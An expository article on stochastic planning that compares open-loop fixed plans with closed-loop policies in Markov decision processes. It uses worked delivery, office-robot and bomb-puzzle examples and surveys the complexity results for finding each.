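# Open-loop plans and closed-loop policies in stochastic planning

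## Planning when actions have uncertain outcomes

Stochastic planning is the task of choosing a series of actions when the agent (the person, firm or machine acting) can predict their effects only as probabilities. Both a parcel-shipping firm and a robot that runs errands in an office face this problem. An open-loop plan sets out the whole series of actions in advance, and the agent carries it out whatever happens. A closed-loop policy is a rule for choosing each action based on what has happened so far. The names come from control engineering, where the loop is closed if information about an action's results returns to the decision maker and open if it doesn't.

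Comparing open-loop plans with closed-loop policies requires a model that can represent both. The usual choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Richard Bellman introduced in 1957. Economists, control engineers, operations researchers and AI researchers have all studied planning under uncertainty, each with their own assumptions and vocabulary. In their survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) treat most AI planning problems as special cases of the MDP.

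### The Markov decision process

Suppose a firm has one truck and one box, both in London, and has to get the box to Paris. Driving always works. Loading works nine times in ten if the truck and the box are in the same city, and unloading works nine times in ten if the box is on the truck. A failed attempt changes nothing. These probabilities come from BoxWorld, a toy problem with several trucks, boxes and cities in Khardon and Sanner's *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference* (2017).

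A finite-horizon MDP describes such a problem with six ingredients:

- A set of states. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. The truck can be in London or Paris, and the box can be in London, in Paris or on the truck, which makes six states.
- A set of actions: load, unload, drive to the other city, or wait. The agent may attempt any action in any state; unloading an empty truck just has no effect.
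- Transition probabilities, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$: the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the truck and the box are both in London and the agent loads, the box is on the truck at the next step with probability 0.9 and still on the ground with probability 0.1.
- A reward $R(s, a)$, a number that measures how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$. Costs, such as fuel, count as negative rewards. BoxWorld pays 10 for each step at which the box is in Paris.
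- A horizon $T$, the number of decisions the agent plans for.
- A start state $s_0$, here the one with truck and box in London. If the agent is unsure where it starts, a probability distribution over states takes its place.

The Markov assumption is that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, so knowing the earlier history wouldn't improve the prediction. This is less restrictive than it sounds because, as Boutilier and colleagues point out, it is a property of the model and not of the thing modelled. If the loading crew gets clumsier after a failure, the modeller can make the assumption hold again by adding "the last attempt failed" to the description of the state, though this increases the number of states. The transition probabilities also include events that the agent doesn't control. In the survey's running example of an office robot, new mail arrives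 with probability 0.2 at each step whatever the robot is doing, and the transition probabilities for every action include that chance.

### Expected total reward

Take $T = 3$ and the actions load, drive, unload. The run can go three ways. Both attempts work, with probability $0.9 \times 1 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Or loading works and unloading fails, with probability 0.09. Or loading fails, with probability 0.1, and the truck arrives in Paris empty. In general, the probability of a particular run of states is the product of its transition probabilities:

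$$\Pr(s_1, \dots, s_T \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Each run has a total reward, the sum of what the agent collects along the way plus a reward $R_T(s_T)$ for the state in which the last action leaves it. The expected total reward is the average of these totals, with each run weighted by its probability:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t) + R_T(s_T)\right] = \sum_{s_1, \dots, s_T} \Pr(s_1, \dots, s_T \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}) \left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t) + R_T(s_T)\right)$$

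For the three-step delivery this comes to $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$, because the box cannot be in Paris before the final state. The formula also works for a policy, with $a_t$ as the action the policy picks at step $t$ of that run. Solving the MDP means finding the plan or policy that maximizes the formula's value.

Papers differ in how they define $T$ and in whether they discount rewards. Some, including *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024), number the states from 1 to $T$, which leaves $T - 1$ decisions; here $T$ always counts decisions. Many textbooks also multiply later rewards by a discount factor, a number below 1 raised to a higher power at each step, mostly to handle problems that never end. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Kochenderfer, 2015) gives the example of one strategy that earns 1 per step and another that earns 100. Over an endless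 run both add up to infinity, so comparing the sums doesn't show which is better. This problem doesn't arise with a known, finite horizon, and the discount factor can then be 1, as *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) notes.

The horizon can change what the agent should do first. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of an office robot that starts empty-handed, with both mail and coffee to deliver. It receives a reward of 3 for each state with no outstanding coffee request and 1 for each state with no undelivered mail. Fetching either item always succeeds, as does delivering the mail, but delivering the coffee succeeds only 30% of the time. With two decisions left, the robot should fetch and deliver the mail for a certain reward of 1, because the expected reward for coffee is only $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$. With three decisions left, it should fetch the coffee first, because it has time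 to try the delivery twice. Mail is now worth 2, one for each of the two states that follow delivery. Coffee is worth $0.3 \times 6 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 2.43$, since success on the first try earns 3 in each of two states and failure leaves a second try with an expected reward of 0.9.

### The probability of reaching a goal

Often nobody cares about rewards along the way. The firm wants the box in Paris by the end, and that's all. An MDP covers this case if the agent receives 1 when the last state $s_T$ belongs to a set of goal states $G$, and 0 otherwise, with no other rewards. The total for any run is then either 1 or 0, and its expected value is the probability of success:

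$$1 \cdot \Pr(s_T \in G) + 0 \cdot \Pr(s_T \notin G) = \Pr(s_T \in G)$$

For the three-step delivery, the goal probability is 0.81. Only the last state earns a reward, which matters because a reward of 1 for every step spent in a goal state would create a different problem that favours early arrival.

Maximizing expected reward can also be translated into maximizing the probability of reaching a goal. Khardon and Sanner rescale the total reward of a run and add a true-or-false variable that is more likely to be true when the total is higher. If the rescaling is linear, with probability 0 for the worst possible total and 1 for the best, the plan or policy with the highest expected reward is also the one most likely to make the variable true. Results about goal probabilities therefore carry over to rewards, and researchers move between the two rather freely.

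A less strict version of the goal problem requires only that the plan succeed with at least a stated probability. Boutilier and colleagues credit this version to Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld. The three-step delivery meets a threshold of 0.8, but to meet a threshold of 0.95 the firm needs time for second attempts.

### Factored states and dynamic Bayesian networks

A small table can hold six states but not the states of a realistic problem, because a state usually consists of several variables and each new variable multiplies the number of combinations. With $n$ true-or-false variables there are $2^n$ states, so twenty variables give more than a million. The full version of the office robot has a location (five possibilities), a degree of tidiness in the lab (five more) and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee, which makes $5 \times 5 \times 2^4 = 400$ states. A state described by several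 variables is called a factored state, and an MDP with such states is a factored MDP. According to *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011), Boutilier and co-workers first proposed representing large MDPs this way in 1995.

The gain comes from the fact that each variable usually depends on only a few others. Where the truck will be next depends on where it is now and on the action. Where the box will be next depends on the box, the truck and the action. The transition probability therefore splits into two small factors:

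$$P(s' \mid s, a) = P(\text{truck}' \mid \text{truck}, a) \times P(\text{box}' \mid \text{box}, \text{truck}, a)$$

Each variable has its own factor. For the robot's action "move counterclockwise", a complete transition table has $400 \times 400 = 160{,}000$ entries, while six separate tables, one per variable, have 66 in total. This example is especially favorable to separate tables because no variable affects any other under this action. Boutilier and colleagues also work out a version in which the robot stops to hand over coffee whenever it reaches the office with some. Location, coffee and the user's request then interact, which raises the total for the separate tables to 118 entries.

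A Bayesian network represents such dependencies as a graph. Each variable is a node, an arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly affects the second, and every node has a table of its probabilities given its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. A dynamic Bayesian network represents a process over time, with one slice for each time step and a copy of every state variable in each slice. The usual reference is *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989), which models how facts persist or lapse over time. Arrows run from the variables at time $t$ to the variables at time $t + 1$, whose tables hold the transition probabilities. A node for the action $a_t$ also has arrows into the next slice.

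For the delivery, a slice consists of the truck and the box. The truck at time $t$ has arrows to both variables at $t + 1$, while the box at time $t$ has an arrow only to the box at $t + 1$. No arrow runs from the box to the truck because the box's position does not affect where the truck goes. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* uses the example of a network of computers, where each machine's status at the next step depends on the machines it is connected to, so the arrows follow the network's connections. An action on one machine changes only that machine's table.

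When the same accident can change two variables, arrows between slices aren't enough. In one variant of the robot problem, a robot that loses its coffee also has a 50% chance of losing any mail it is carrying. Multiplying separate probabilities for coffee and mail would give the wrong probability of losing both, so the network needs an extra arrow from coffee to mail within the same slice.

Once the network is laid out for all $T$ steps, evaluating a fixed plan is a routine probability calculation. Khardon and Sanner attach a goal node to the last slice, set the start state and the actions to known values, and compute the probability of the goal. Finding the best actions in such a network is marginal MAP inference, which maximises over the action nodes after summing over the states. But the network shortens only the description of the problem. The robot still has 400 states, so a table that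 assigns an action to each state still has 400 entries.

### The price of deciding in advance

An agent observes the state fully if it learns the exact state before each action, partly if it gets only incomplete or noisy evidence, and not at all if it receives no evidence after it starts. An agent that observes the state partly has to work with a belief state, a probability distribution over the states it may be in. The office robot is in this position if its mail sensor works only in the mailroom, misses 8% of the mail that is there, and reports mail 5% of the time when there is none.

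An agent that observes nothing must follow a fixed sequence of actions, but an agent that can observe may still prefer such a sequence because it is simpler to find and store. What does an agent lose if it must choose every action before it starts?

If an agent knows the start state and every action has a single certain outcome, it loses nothing by committing to a fixed sequence of actions, because it can work out in advance everything it would have observed. Boutilier and colleagues note that traditional AI planning mostly made these assumptions, which is why plain sequences of actions were enough.

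When outcomes are uncertain, a fixed plan can earn less than the best policy, but it doesn't always. With three decisions left, the coffee robot can commit to "fetch coffee, deliver, deliver" and earn 2.43, the same as the best policy. If the first delivery succeeds, the second has no effect, but no other action would have been better in that last step.

The delivery firm does lose something by following a fixed plan once it has time for retries. With five steps, its best fixed plan is to load twice, drive, and unload twice, and the box arrives with probability $0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.9801$. A driver who can see the box will load until it is on the truck, drive, and spend the remaining steps unloading. This driver can split four attempts between loading and unloading as needed and fails only if fewer than two succeed, so the box arrives with probability 0.9963. The fixed plan fails more than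 five times as often because it sometimes wastes a step loading a box that is already on the truck.

Kochenderfer gives an example in which the loss is much larger, and Murphy reuses it. The agent makes two moves, each up or down. If it starts by going down, it earns 20 for certain. If it starts by going up, it lands in one of two places with equal probability. In one, moving up earns 30 and moving down earns nothing. In the other, the rewards are reversed. A fixed plan that starts with up therefore earns 15 on average, whatever its second move, so the best fixed plan starts with down and earns 20. An agent that can see where it landed before its second move goes up first and earns 30 every time. Committing in advance reduces the reward by a third and changes the best first move, because going up first is better only if the agent can see where it lands before moving again.

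## What a fixed plan and a policy are, and what each can express

An open-loop plan for horizon $T$ is a sequence of $T$ actions, $(a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{T-1})$, which the agent chooses before it starts. At step $t$ it takes action $a_t$, whatever state it is in.

A closed-loop policy is a set of $T$ rules, one for each step. The rule for step $t$ gives the probability $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For each state and step, these probabilities add up to 1 over all actions. The policy is deterministic if, in each state at each step, one action has probability 1, and $\pi_t(s)$ then stands for that action.

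A plan has expected total reward $J(a_0, \dots, a_{T-1})$, and a policy has expected total reward $J(\pi)$. The value gap is the highest $J$ any policy achieves minus the highest $J$ any plan achieves, with the same model, start and horizon.

The best action can depend on the step number $t$ in $\pi_t$. Suppose an employee with five working days left earns 1 for each day worked, or can quit on any day and receive 10 instead. The best plan is to work for four days and quit on the fifth, for a total of 14. A deterministic rule that ignores the date earns at most 10, by having the employee quit on the first day. This is why Khardon and Sanner use a separate policy for each step of a finite-horizon problem.

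### Conformant plans

AI researchers often call an open-loop plan made under uncertainty a conformant plan. In *Expressive Planning and Explicit Knowledge*, Goldman and Boddy (1996) wrote of "conformant or 'fail-safe' plans" and gave conformant motion as an example. A robot that doesn't know exactly where it is can move towards a wall for at least the greatest distance the wall could be from it. The robot ends up at the wall wherever it started, so it can infer its position without a sensor.

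Their main test was a puzzle Drew McDermott published in 1987. One of two packages contains a bomb, and immersion in a toilet disarms it. If the agent can't tell the packages apart, it can put both in the toilet, one after the other. In a second version only one package fits, but the agent has a bomb detector. It then needs a plan with a branch, so that it can find the bomb and immerse whichever package contains it.

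Bonet and Geffner's *Planning with Incomplete Information* (2000) credits the term "conformant planning" to Smith and Weld's *Conformant Graphplan* (1998). Smith and Weld define a conformant plan as one that has no branches, uses no sensor information, and succeeds whichever of the allowed states the world is in. Such plans are useful when acting is easier than checking. For example, it may be hard to determine whether a surgical instrument is sterile, but easy to sterilize it anyway.

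Their program builds a separate graph of actions and their effects for each possible world, then searches for actions that reach the goal in all of them. An agent without sensors cannot confine an action to one world, so the program also has to check what each action would do in the others. In one variant of the bomb puzzle, immersing a package clogs the toilet. If the agent cannot flush it, no conformant plan exists, because the first package immersed may be harmless. If it can, a plan for seven packages takes thirteen steps: seven immersions with six flushes between them.

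Smith and Weld's program does not use the probabilities of the possible worlds. They contrast it with Buridan, an earlier conformant planner by Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld, which does. Khardon and Sanner also use probabilities, defining a conformant plan as the sequence of actions most likely to reach the goal.

The London-to-Paris delivery has no conformant plan in the strict sense, because all the attempts to load the box may fail, however many the plan contains. Neither the three-step plan, which succeeds with probability 0.81, nor the five-step plan, which succeeds with probability 0.9801, meets the strict definition, but the probabilistic definition lets us rank them. If a strict conformant plan exists, it reaches the goal with probability 1, so no policy can have a higher chance of success.

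"Open-loop" has another meaning in the theory of stochastic differential equations, which describe systems under continuous random disturbance. There, an open-loop control may depend on the disturbances so far, but it doesn't have to be written as a function of the state. Yong and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Equivalence of Stochastic Optimal Control Problems with Open and Closed Loop Controls*, note that in the standard literature open-loop and closed-loop controls have equal value under suitable regularity conditions. Fixed plans can still do worse than policies in planning problems, because they can't respond to disturbances as these open-loop controls can.

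### Why the best policy is never worse than the best plan

For any plan $(a_0, \dots, a_{T-1})$, define a policy that takes the plan's action in every state:

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{for every state } s$$

An agent with this policy could look at the state, but what it sees makes no difference. It takes the same actions as under the plan, so every run of states has the same probability and the same total reward. The policy and the plan therefore have equal value. Since every plan has a matching policy, the best policy is worth at least as much as the best plan:

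$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \;\geq\; \max_{a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}} J(a_0, \dots, a_{T-1})$$

This result applies only to the best policy, and a bad policy can easily be worse than a good plan. The agent must also be free to use any policy. The employee who has to follow a rule that ignores the date earns 10, but would earn 14 with the best fixed plan.

An agent without observations cannot do better than the best fixed plan by choosing its plan at random. If it draws each plan with probability $q(a_0, \dots, a_{T-1})$, its expected reward is the average of the plans' values weighted by these probabilities, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. Drawing a separate random action at each step doesn't help either, since this is just another way of drawing a whole plan.

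The same reasoning applies to a policy in each state, so at least one of the best policies is always deterministic. This assumes that the transition probabilities don't depend on how the agent picks its actions. The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can predict a fixed plan and beat it, so randomizing helps.

Letting a policy depend on the whole history of states and actions doesn't increase its expected reward if the agent observes the state fully. Suppose two histories lead to the same state at the same step, but the agent would continue differently after each. Under the Markov assumption, the expected future reward of each continuation is the same after both histories, and the agent can no longer change the rewards it has already collected. It can therefore use the better continuation in both cases without lowering its expected total reward. Making this change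 at every step, from the last back to the first, produces a policy that depends only on the state and the step. If the box is on the truck in London with three steps left, the driver should leave for Paris, however many attempts the loading took. An agent that observes the state only partly does need its history, because earlier observations are evidence about the current state.

### How observation can change the first action

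The two-move example from Kochenderfer and Murphy has nine states: the start, three states that the first move can reach, and five final states. The table lists all four fixed plans and the best policy. A and B are the two equally likely states that going up first can lead to.

| What the agent does | Reward if up leads to A | Reward if up leads to B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, then up | 30 | 0 | 15 |
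| Up, then down | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Down, then up | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Down, then down | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Policy: up, then up in A and down in B | 30 | 30 | 30 |

An agent that tosses a coin to choose between "up, then up" and "up, then down" still earns 15 on average, because its second move is as likely to be wrong as right for the state it has landed in.

The best fixed plan starts by going down, while the best policy starts by going up. An agent therefore can't take the first action of the best plan and rely on later observations to correct it, because after going down it can no longer get the 30.

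The best plan and the best policy can start with the same action. In the five-step delivery, both start by loading. If the first attempt works, a driver following the policy leaves for Paris, while one following the plan wastes a step on loading again. If the first two attempts fail, the driver following the policy tries a third time, while the one following the plan leaves with an empty truck.

Changing the reward for going down in the two-move example shows when each of these happens. Call this reward $c$ and leave everything else as it is:

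- If $c$ is below 15, the best plan and the best policy both start with up. The plan earns 15 and the policy 30, a gap of 15.
- If $c$ is between 15 and 30, the plan starts with down and the policy with up. The gap is $30 - c$, which is 10 in the original example.
- If $c$ is above 30, both start with down and there is no gap.

The gap between the plan and the policy is therefore largest when both start with the same action, so comparing their first actions is a poor way to judge how much the agent loses by committing in advance.

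### Conditional, nominal and revised plans

A conditional plan, such as "Load; if the box is on the truck, drive, and otherwise load again", is a closed-loop policy because its later actions depend on what the agent observes. It is easy to mistake for an open-loop plan because the agent can write it out in full before it starts.

*The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 1997) compares a fixed plan with a conditional one for building a sand castle. Each attempt to dig a moat succeeds with probability 0.5. Building the castle succeeds with probability 0.5 if there is a moat and 0.25 if there isn't. A fixed plan that digs twice and then builds once succeeds with probability 0.4375. A conditional plan that digs until there is a moat, up to three times, and then builds once succeeds with probability 0.46875.

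However, the conditional plan can take four steps and the fixed plan only three, so these figures don't measure a value gap. A fixed plan to dig three times and then build also succeeds with probability 0.46875, so branching only saves some digging. A fixed plan that skips the moat and tries to build the castle four times succeeds with probability $1 - 0.75^4 \approx 0.68$. No four-step policy does better, so the value gap for four steps is zero.

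A nominal plan is a fixed sequence of actions that the planner chooses as if every action had a single predictable outcome. A common choice is the most likely outcome, as Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray explain in *Online Planning*, a chapter of their 2022 textbook. In the delivery problem, every attempt to load or unload will most likely succeed. If the planner assumes success, "load, drive, unload" always works and a second attempt adds nothing. With five steps available, the planner may well have the truck wait for the last two. The box then arrives with probability 0.81, compared with 0.9801 under the best fixed plan. Both plans ignore observations, so the loss comes entirely from ignoring the other possible outcomes.

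The two-move example shows a different form of the same error. Up is equally likely to lead to A or B, so neither is the most likely outcome and the planner has to pick one. If it picks A, it chooses "up, then up" and predicts that the plan will earn 30, but the plan earns 15 on average, less than the 20 for going down. A nominal plan's poor performance therefore isn't enough to show that the agent needed observations, because a better fixed plan might have been available.

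*Online Planning* also describes a fixed plan for the worst case, which maximizes the reward the agent would get if every uncertain outcome went against it. In the two-move example, this criterion selects down, which guarantees a reward of 20. It doesn't help choose a plan for the delivery, because under every plan the worst case is that the box never leaves London. The chapter warns that worst-case planning can make an agent extremely conservative, and mentions ignoring the least likely outcomes as one remedy.

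In model predictive control, an agent computes a fixed plan, carries out its first action, observes the result and then plans again. Murphy gives "open loop planning" as another name for this method, and *Online Planning* also treats it under that heading. The name fits the calculation of each plan, which ignores future observations. But the agent's later actions depend on what it has seen, so its behaviour over the whole run is closed-loop. In one of the chapter's examples, a vehicle first plans to pass an obstacle on the right, but the obstacle moves and the vehicle has to replan and pass on the left. With a fixed plan, it would have stayed on its original course.

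### When a fixed plan is as good as any policy

If every action has one certain outcome and the agent knows its start state, the value gap is zero. Let $f(s, a)$ be the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and take the best deterministic policy. The agent can trace what this policy would do without moving at all:

$$a_0 = \pi_0(s_0), \quad s_1 = f(s_0, a_0), \quad a_1 = \pi_1(s_1), \quad s_2 = f(s_1, a_1), \quad \dots$$

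The actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$ form a fixed plan. Following it takes the agent through the same states as the policy and earns the same total reward, so the best plan is worth at least as much as the best policy. The previous argument showed that the best policy is worth at least as much as the best plan, so their values are equal. The policy also specifies actions for states the agent never reaches, but these don't affect its value.

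This equality holds within the model. The vehicle's planner used a deterministic model, in which no policy could improve on the plan it found. The vehicle needed to change course because the obstacle moved in a way the model did not include.

Even when every action has a certain outcome, a fixed plan can do worse than a policy if the agent doesn't know the starting state. In the second version of the bomb puzzle, immersion and the detector always work. If the bomb is equally likely to be in either package, a fixed plan can immerse only one of them and succeeds half the time, while an agent that uses the detector first always succeeds. The value gap is 0.5, although nothing random happens after the start. An unknown start doesn't always create a gap, however. In the first version the agent also doesn't know where the bomb is, but the fixed plan of immersing both packages always works.

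## How many plans and policies there are, and how hard the best one is to find

If the model lists every state, the best fixed plan is usually harder to find than the best policy, even though there are far fewer plans than policies.

### Counting the candidates

Let $|A|$ be the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. A fixed plan has one action for each of $T$ steps, and any action can go at any step, so there are $|A|^T$ plans. With two actions and five steps, there are $2^5 = 32$.

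A deterministic policy assigns an action to each state at each step. This takes $|S|T$ choices, so there are $|A|^{|S|T}$ policies. With ten states, two actions and five steps, the number is $2^{50}$, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Many of these policies differ only in situations the agent never meets. For example, if the agent knows its start state, only one of the ten choices for the first step matters. That leaves 41 choices and $2^{41}$ policies, or about 2.2 trillion.

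An agent that observes the state only partly may need to remember everything it has observed. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, represent what such an agent can do as a policy tree. The top node holds the first action. One branch leaves it for each possible observation, and each branch leads to a node with the next action, down to level $T$. If $|O|$ is the number of possible observations, the levels have $1, |O|, |O|^2, \dots$ nodes, and the whole tree has

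$$1 + |O| + |O|^2 + \dots + |O|^{T-1} = \frac{|O|^T - 1}{|O| - 1}$$

Any action can go in any node, so the number of trees is

$$|A|^{(|O|^T - 1)/(|O| - 1)}$$

Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2007) give the same formula in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*. With ten observations and five steps, a tree has 11,111 nodes. With two actions, there are $2^{11111}$ possible trees, a number with 3,345 digits. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) works through a smaller example with three actions, two observations and two steps, in which a tree has three nodes and there are $3^3 = 27$ trees. If there is only one possible observation, it gives the agent no information, and the tree is a single chain of $T$ actions, which is a fixed plan.

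When the ten observations are the ten states, there are still far more trees than policies, because a tree can prescribe different actions after two histories that end in the same state. An agent that fully observes the state gains nothing from choosing differently in those cases, so it can ignore nearly all of the trees.

### The size of one plan or policy

In all three cases, each entry in a candidate is one action, so the number of candidates is $|A|$ raised to the number of entries. The table shows both numbers for two actions and ten states or observations.

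| | Entries, 5 steps | Candidates, 5 steps | Entries, 6 steps | Candidates, 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 5 | $2^5$ | 6 | $2^6$ |
| Policy | 50 | $2^{50}$ | 60 | $2^{60}$ |
| Policy tree | 11,111 | $2^{11111}$ | 111,111 | $2^{111111}$ |

The number of candidates and the size of each one cause different problems. Having many candidates slows a planner that tries them one at a time, but a better method may not need to try them all. If a single candidate is enormous, every method that writes out the answer in full will be slow, and the agent also has to store the result.

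When the state is factored into $n$ true-or-false variables, a policy table has $2^n T$ entries. With twenty variables and five steps, the table has more than five million entries, while a fixed plan has only five.

A policy doesn't have to be written as a table. Liberatore (2011), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. "Always toss the third coin" is a complete policy that covers all 1,024 states. Liberatore shows that even if a policy can be any circuit of logic gates that takes in the state and outputs an action, the length of the shortest best policy for some problems grows faster than any fixed power of the length of the problem's description. This holds even if the horizon is no longer than such a power. The result assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a large family of complexity classes, does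 not collapse, and researchers consider a collapse unlikely.

Liberatore also warns against inferring the size of a solution from the difficulty of finding it. For example, no general method can always determine whether a given computer program will ever stop, even though the answer is just "yes" or "no".

### Finding the best policy without trying them all

Dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards from the end. Let $V_t(s)$ be the highest expected reward the agent can still collect if it is in state $s$ at step $t$. After the last action only the final reward remains, so $V_T(s) = R_T(s)$. For each earlier step,

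$$V_t(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s, a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \right]$$

The action that gives the maximum becomes the policy's action for that state and step. This method is also called value iteration.

For the London-to-Paris delivery, $V_t(s)$ is the highest probability of getting the box to Paris in the time left. The table gives its value in three of the six states.

| Decisions left | Box on truck in Paris | Box on truck in London | Truck and box both in London, box not loaded |
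|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.972 |
| 5 | 0.99999 | 0.9999 | 0.9963 |

Each row depends only on the row above it. With five decisions left and the box still on the ground in London, the driver should try to load it. Loading works with probability 0.9, which puts the box on the truck with four decisions left and a 0.999 chance of success. If loading fails, the box is still on the ground with four decisions left, and the chance of success is 0.972. The value of the best five-step policy is therefore $0.9 \times 0.999 + 0.1 \times 0.972 = 0.9963$.

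At each of $T$ steps, the planner considers $|A|$ actions in each of $|S|$ states and sums over up to $|S|$ next states. The time is therefore proportional to $T|S|^2|A|$, consistent with the time per step that Boutilier and colleagues give. For ten states, two actions and five steps, the planner can find the best of $2^{50}$ policies with about 1,000 multiplications. Choosing an action for one state doesn't restrict the choice for any other, so the planner can make 50 separate decisions between two actions without comparing whole policies.

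A planner can also use the structure of policy trees. Aras and colleagues describe a tree by the sequences of actions and observations that lead to its nodes. For two actions, ten observations and five steps, there are 336,842 possible sequences, and each tree consists of 11,111 of them. The planner can therefore search for a consistent set of sequences without listing the $2^{11111}$ trees. They developed this method for teams whose members can't share their observations. On a standard test problem with four steps, it took 72 seconds, compared with several hours for earlier exact methods.

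### Why the best fixed plan is harder to find

At each step, a fixed plan has to use the same action in every state the agent might be in. In the five-step delivery, working backwards would mean choosing the last three actions before the first two, but the best ending depends on how the plan starts. It is "drive, unload, unload" after "load, load", and three unloads after "load, drive". Dynamic programming avoids this problem by storing a separate answer for each state the agent might be in.

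The planner could instead work backwards over probability distributions, since the best remaining actions depend only on how likely each state is at that point. But every sequence of $t$ actions can produce a different distribution, so there may be $|A|^t$ of them.

Another option is to evaluate every plan. Updating the probabilities of all the states at each step takes about $T|S|^2$ multiplications per plan. With ten states, two actions and five steps, evaluating all 32 plans takes 16,000 multiplications, which is more than dynamic programming takes but still trivial. With 50 steps, dynamic programming takes 10,000 multiplications, while evaluating all $2^{50}$ plans takes about $5.6 \times 10^{18}$.

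A result from complexity theory makes it doubtful that any method is much better than trying every plan. Complexity theorists usually study yes-or-no questions, such as whether any plan reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold. They put a question in the class P if a program can always answer it in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Here the proof is a plan whose probability of reaching the goal is above the threshold.

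Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best finite-horizon policy is P-complete if the agent observes the state fully, and NP-complete if it observes nothing. Both results assume that the model lists every state and that the horizon is polynomial, meaning at most some fixed power of the length of the model's description. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently. A polynomial-time method for the case without observations would therefore give one for every problem in NP. The fully observed case can be solved in polynomial time, but dividing the work among many processors probably can't make it much faster.

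Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, prove that finding a fixed plan is NP-hard by translating logic puzzles into planning problems. One of their examples has three variables, each of which can be true or false, and two clauses:

$$(x_1 \text{ or not } x_2) \quad \text{and} \quad (\text{not } x_1 \text{ or } x_3)$$

The puzzle is to set the variables so that both clauses are true. In the planning problem, the first action picks one clause at random. Each of the next three actions sets one variable, and the state records whether the chosen clause is true yet. The fifth action takes the agent to the goal if the chosen clause is true.

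A fixed plan sets the variables the same way whichever clause came up, so its chance of success is the fraction of clauses those settings make true. It succeeds with probability 1 only if the settings solve the puzzle, for example by making $x_1$ and $x_3$ true. The planning problem has 19 states, and the number grows modestly as the puzzle gets larger. A fast way to find the best fixed plan would therefore let us solve any such puzzle quickly, and deciding whether these puzzles have a solution is NP-complete.

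An agent that can see which clause came up always reaches the goal, even if the clauses contradict each other, because it only has to satisfy that clause. It can make $x_1$ true when one clause comes up and false when the other does.

Accepting a worse plan doesn't necessarily make the search easier. *On the complexity of partially observed Markov decision processes* strengthens the 1987 result by proving that, without observations, finding even a very weak approximation to the best strategy is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. However, all these results concern the hardest cases. With four actions, the five-step delivery has only 1,024 plans, which a computer can check almost instantly.

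### When variables describe the states

Dynamic programming takes polynomial time only relative to the length of a list of all the states. If the input is a dynamic Bayesian network, it may be short, but the basic method still has to calculate a value for every state at every step. Goldsmith and two colleagues studied how hard planning is relative to the length of such compact descriptions. Their paper *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* compares these results with those for listed states.

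In a compactly described problem, even evaluating a given plan is hard. Deciding whether a fixed plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold is complete for PP (probabilistic polynomial time). A typical PP question is whether more than half of all settings of a formula's variables make the formula true. Finding one such setting doesn't prove that the answer is yes, and with $n$ variables there are $2^n$ settings to count. Littman and colleagues turn this question into a planning problem with a single action, which sets all the variables at random and checks the formula. Taking that action once succeeds with a probability above one half exactly when most settings make the formula true, so evaluating even a one-step plan can be hard.

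Finding a fixed plan adds a search on top of this calculation. Deciding whether a good enough plan exists is complete for NP$^{\text{PP}}$, the class of problems a program could solve in polynomial time by guessing an answer and checking it with an instant solver for PP questions. Littman and colleagues illustrate the class with a formula whose variables fall into two groups. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the first group makes the formula true for most settings of the second. In planning, the first group corresponds to the agent's actions and the second to chance outcomes. Marginal MAP has the same structure, which is why it is so hard in general.

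This result applies to plans with no more steps than the length of the problem's description, so the horizon is polynomial too. It also covers conditional plans if the steps on all branches together stay within this limit, so allowing branches in plans this small doesn't put the problem in a harder class. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* reports the same two classes for agents that partially observe the state and follow a small policy for a finite number of steps, with PP for calculating a policy's expected reward and NP$^{\text{PP}}$ for finding the best small policy.

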